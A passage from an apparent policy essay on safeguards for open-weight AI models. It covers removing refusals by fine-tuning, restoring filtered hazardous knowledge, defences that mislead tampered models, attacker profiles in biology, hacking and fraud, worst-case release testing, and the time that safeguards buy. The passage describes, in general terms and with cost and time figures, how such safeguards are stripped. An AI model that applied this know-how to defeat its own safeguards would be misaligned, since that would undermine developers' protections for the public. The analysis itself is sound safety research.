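The other objection is that the text may be easier to get than it seems. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a bottleneck training data is, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that nobody understands how the effort of collecting hazardous text relates to how well fine-tuning on it works. The group could also shrink to one person, because a microbiologist with a good coding agent might soon have enough of both skills, although nobody has tested this.

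Someone could even restore the filtered knowledge without meaning any harm. Wallace and colleagues note that training a model for ordinary science can also give it dangerous abilities. For example, a hospital laboratory might fine-tune a filtered model on virology papers and share it with colleagues elsewhere. The laboratory would have the skills to do this and good reason to publish the model. This is more likely if the developer's filter was broad, because more honest researchers would then need the knowledge it removed. A narrower filter gives them less reason to undo it, but probably leaves more hazardous knowledge in the model.

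A newer kind of defence makes the distinction between the two cases less clear. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes training a model so that, once somebody removes its refusals, it gives fluent but false answers about hazardous details. The best hobbyist can still remove the refusals and publish the model, but people who download it can't rely on its answers. The paper's main claim excludes attackers who can get the correct values elsewhere. Such a defence would therefore work best against someone like Colin, who can't check an answer about chemistry, and worst against a trained chemist. Casper and colleagues warn that researchers still struggle to teach models false beliefs that hold up across different questions without disturbing related knowledge. If the errors spread, someone who innocently asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix might also get a false answer.

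### Harm and skill in biology, hacking and fraud

The right target also depends on who could do the most damage with a tampered model, and that differs between kinds of harm.

In biology, developers worry a great deal about novices. OpenAI's "High" level covers helping a novice with a known biological threat, and Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out such help. But the novice wouldn't do the tampering. Someone more skilled would have to restore the model's knowledge first, so developers keep this help from novices by stopping that more skilled group.

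Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations. These attackers are the most able to modify a model themselves or find one that already suits them. Refusals that stop hobbyists would do little against them, and filtering out hacking knowledge could also weaken defenders.

Fraud is different again because many people can each do limited harm. Bengio and colleagues say that the use of AI for scams and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain scarce. A scam message takes little expert knowledge to write, and a request for one can look like a request for an ordinary email, so even a safeguard that nobody could remove would miss much of this misuse.

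| Domain | Who might cause the worst harm | Most useful target for a safeguard in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | A group with trained people, or a novice who gets its model | A group with both machine-learning and biological skill |
| Hacking | Advanced criminal or state hackers | The best hobbyist, mainly to limit lesser attacks; the most advanced attackers are probably out of reach |
| Fraud | Large numbers of end users | The best hobbyist, for openly criminal requests; little in the weights will stop the rest |

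The table is a judgement that could change as models improve. If an AI agent could run a serious cyberattack for someone with no training, novices would matter as much in hacking as they do in biology.

### Assuming the worst before release

A developer can use a stricter standard for deciding whether to release a model than for designing its safeguards. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by its "upper envelope", meaning the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it by fine-tuning. By that standard, an ability that would be acceptable in a closed model may be too dangerous to release openly. They recommend that a developer fully release a model only if the risk would remain acceptable after someone had stripped its safeguards or maliciously retrained it, and suspend the release of a model that crosses certain danger thresholds.

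The case for this is that the developer can't take the weights back. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a safeguarded model and the same model with its safeguards removed widens as models get larger. Experience with small stripped models could therefore lead a developer to underestimate the danger of a large one.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss when they simulated a well-funded attacker. They also asked how much more dangerous the retrained model would be than models people could already get, and gave that comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases.

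That comparison answers the objection that worst-case thinking could block a useful model to deny attackers something they already have. But the comparison also lets every developer justify a release by pointing to the previous one. If each of ten releases made an attack 5% more likely to succeed than the one before, no single increase would look alarming, but the total increase would be 63%. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the accumulated change from time to time.

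Worst-case testing can also mislead if the imagined attacker is unrealistic. A model that becomes dangerous only after a million dollars of expert training poses a different problem from one that becomes dangerous in ten minutes, and a developer should test for both. The worst case is also the normal case for a model trained to refuse harmful requests, because a copy with the refusals removed will probably be available within days. It is less clear how many groups could do what the testers did to add dangerous knowledge that a model lacks.

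### Acting outside the weights

If attackers eventually defeat every safeguard in the weights, perhaps developers and governments should put their effort elsewhere. *The Open-Weight Paradox* makes one version of this argument. It matches threats to four kinds of control: hardware, software, institutions and legal liability. Against someone who fine-tunes away a model's refusals, for example, it proposes safety tests before release, chips that log training runs, and liability for companies that deploy modified models. It concludes that no single kind of control is enough.

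The same paper argues that restricting access without offering an alternative pushes people towards channels nobody can supervise. Its evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using banned AI tools. These cases show that people get round restrictions on chips and software, but they are little evidence of whether dangerous tampering would increase, since an employee who uses a forbidden chatbot to write a report poses a quite different risk.

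Logging chips would also miss the easiest attacks. People can remove refusals with graphics cards they already own, and O'Brien and colleagues' four long fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours in total on two processors. To catch jobs that small, a system would have to monitor an enormous amount of harmless work.

Defences further from the model look more promising. Tse and colleagues mention mandatory checks by companies that make DNA to order, better detection of cyberattacks, and teaching the public to recognise manipulation. A DNA company that refuses to make part of a dangerous virus stops the customer regardless of which model they used, if any. This check could hinder even a group that had modified a model in private, which no hub could do.

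But the developer of a model usually doesn't control these defences, and some countries may not have them. Tse and colleagues accept that the same model could be safe enough for one society and too dangerous for another. This is a problem for open-weight models because their weights are released to every society at once. Action by hubs also has gaps, because when people modify a model and upload it again, the original's restrictions on use often don't carry over to the new page.

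*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers are the first line of defence and should still build safeguards into the model itself, though it describes the available methods as early-stage. This seems right for hazardous knowledge, where filtering has provided protection that later controls can't easily replace. It is less convincing for refusals, where money spent on defences outside the model may well do more.

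### What delay and extra cost can buy

A safeguard can be worth having even if somebody eventually breaks it, because it gives defenders more time. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months, during which defenders can use the closed models to find and repair weaknesses. If an open-weight model catches up after eight months and its safeguard holds for another four, defenders have a year instead of eight months. Today's refusals add almost no time, since Tech Against Terrorism found that a version without them appears within three days on average.

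How much the extra time helps depends on what people do with it. It could be very valuable against hacking, because a model that finds a flaw in a program is much less useful to attackers once most users have installed the fix. For this reason, Z.ai let security partners examine GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. Biological knowledge doesn't go out of date in the same way, so four more months would help against biological attacks mainly if governments used them to introduce something like DNA screening.

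A safeguard can deter some attackers completely if it makes them need more of something they lack. Suppose that the twentyfold increase in required text that Glarou and Jaggi achieved with a small model also held for O'Brien and colleagues' four fine-tuning runs. The processor time for all four would then cost about $3,400 instead of about $170. A determined individual could pay that, and an organised group could pay it easily, but finding billions of tokens of relevant text would be much harder. A group that has to hire specialists and search for material also has more chances to make mistakes, fall out or attract police attention.

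Glarou and Jaggi also found that larger models lost less ordinary ability for a given amount of resistance. That is encouraging, although their largest model had only one billion parameters.

The delay ends early if another developer releases an equally capable model without the safeguard, because an attacker will use that one instead. One company's filtering could delay attackers by a year or a week, depending on what its competitors do. This is a strong argument for developers to adopt such measures together. It also means that a company can't work out the value of its safeguard from its own tests.

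Counting on the delay is also risky. Tse and colleagues warn that the usual tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are. If a company expects a safeguard to hold for a year, it might publish a model it would otherwise have kept closed. If somebody then breaks the safeguard in a week, the safeguard has left everyone worse off. A developer can welcome any delay, but it should publish only a model whose release it could defend even if the delay turned out to be very short.
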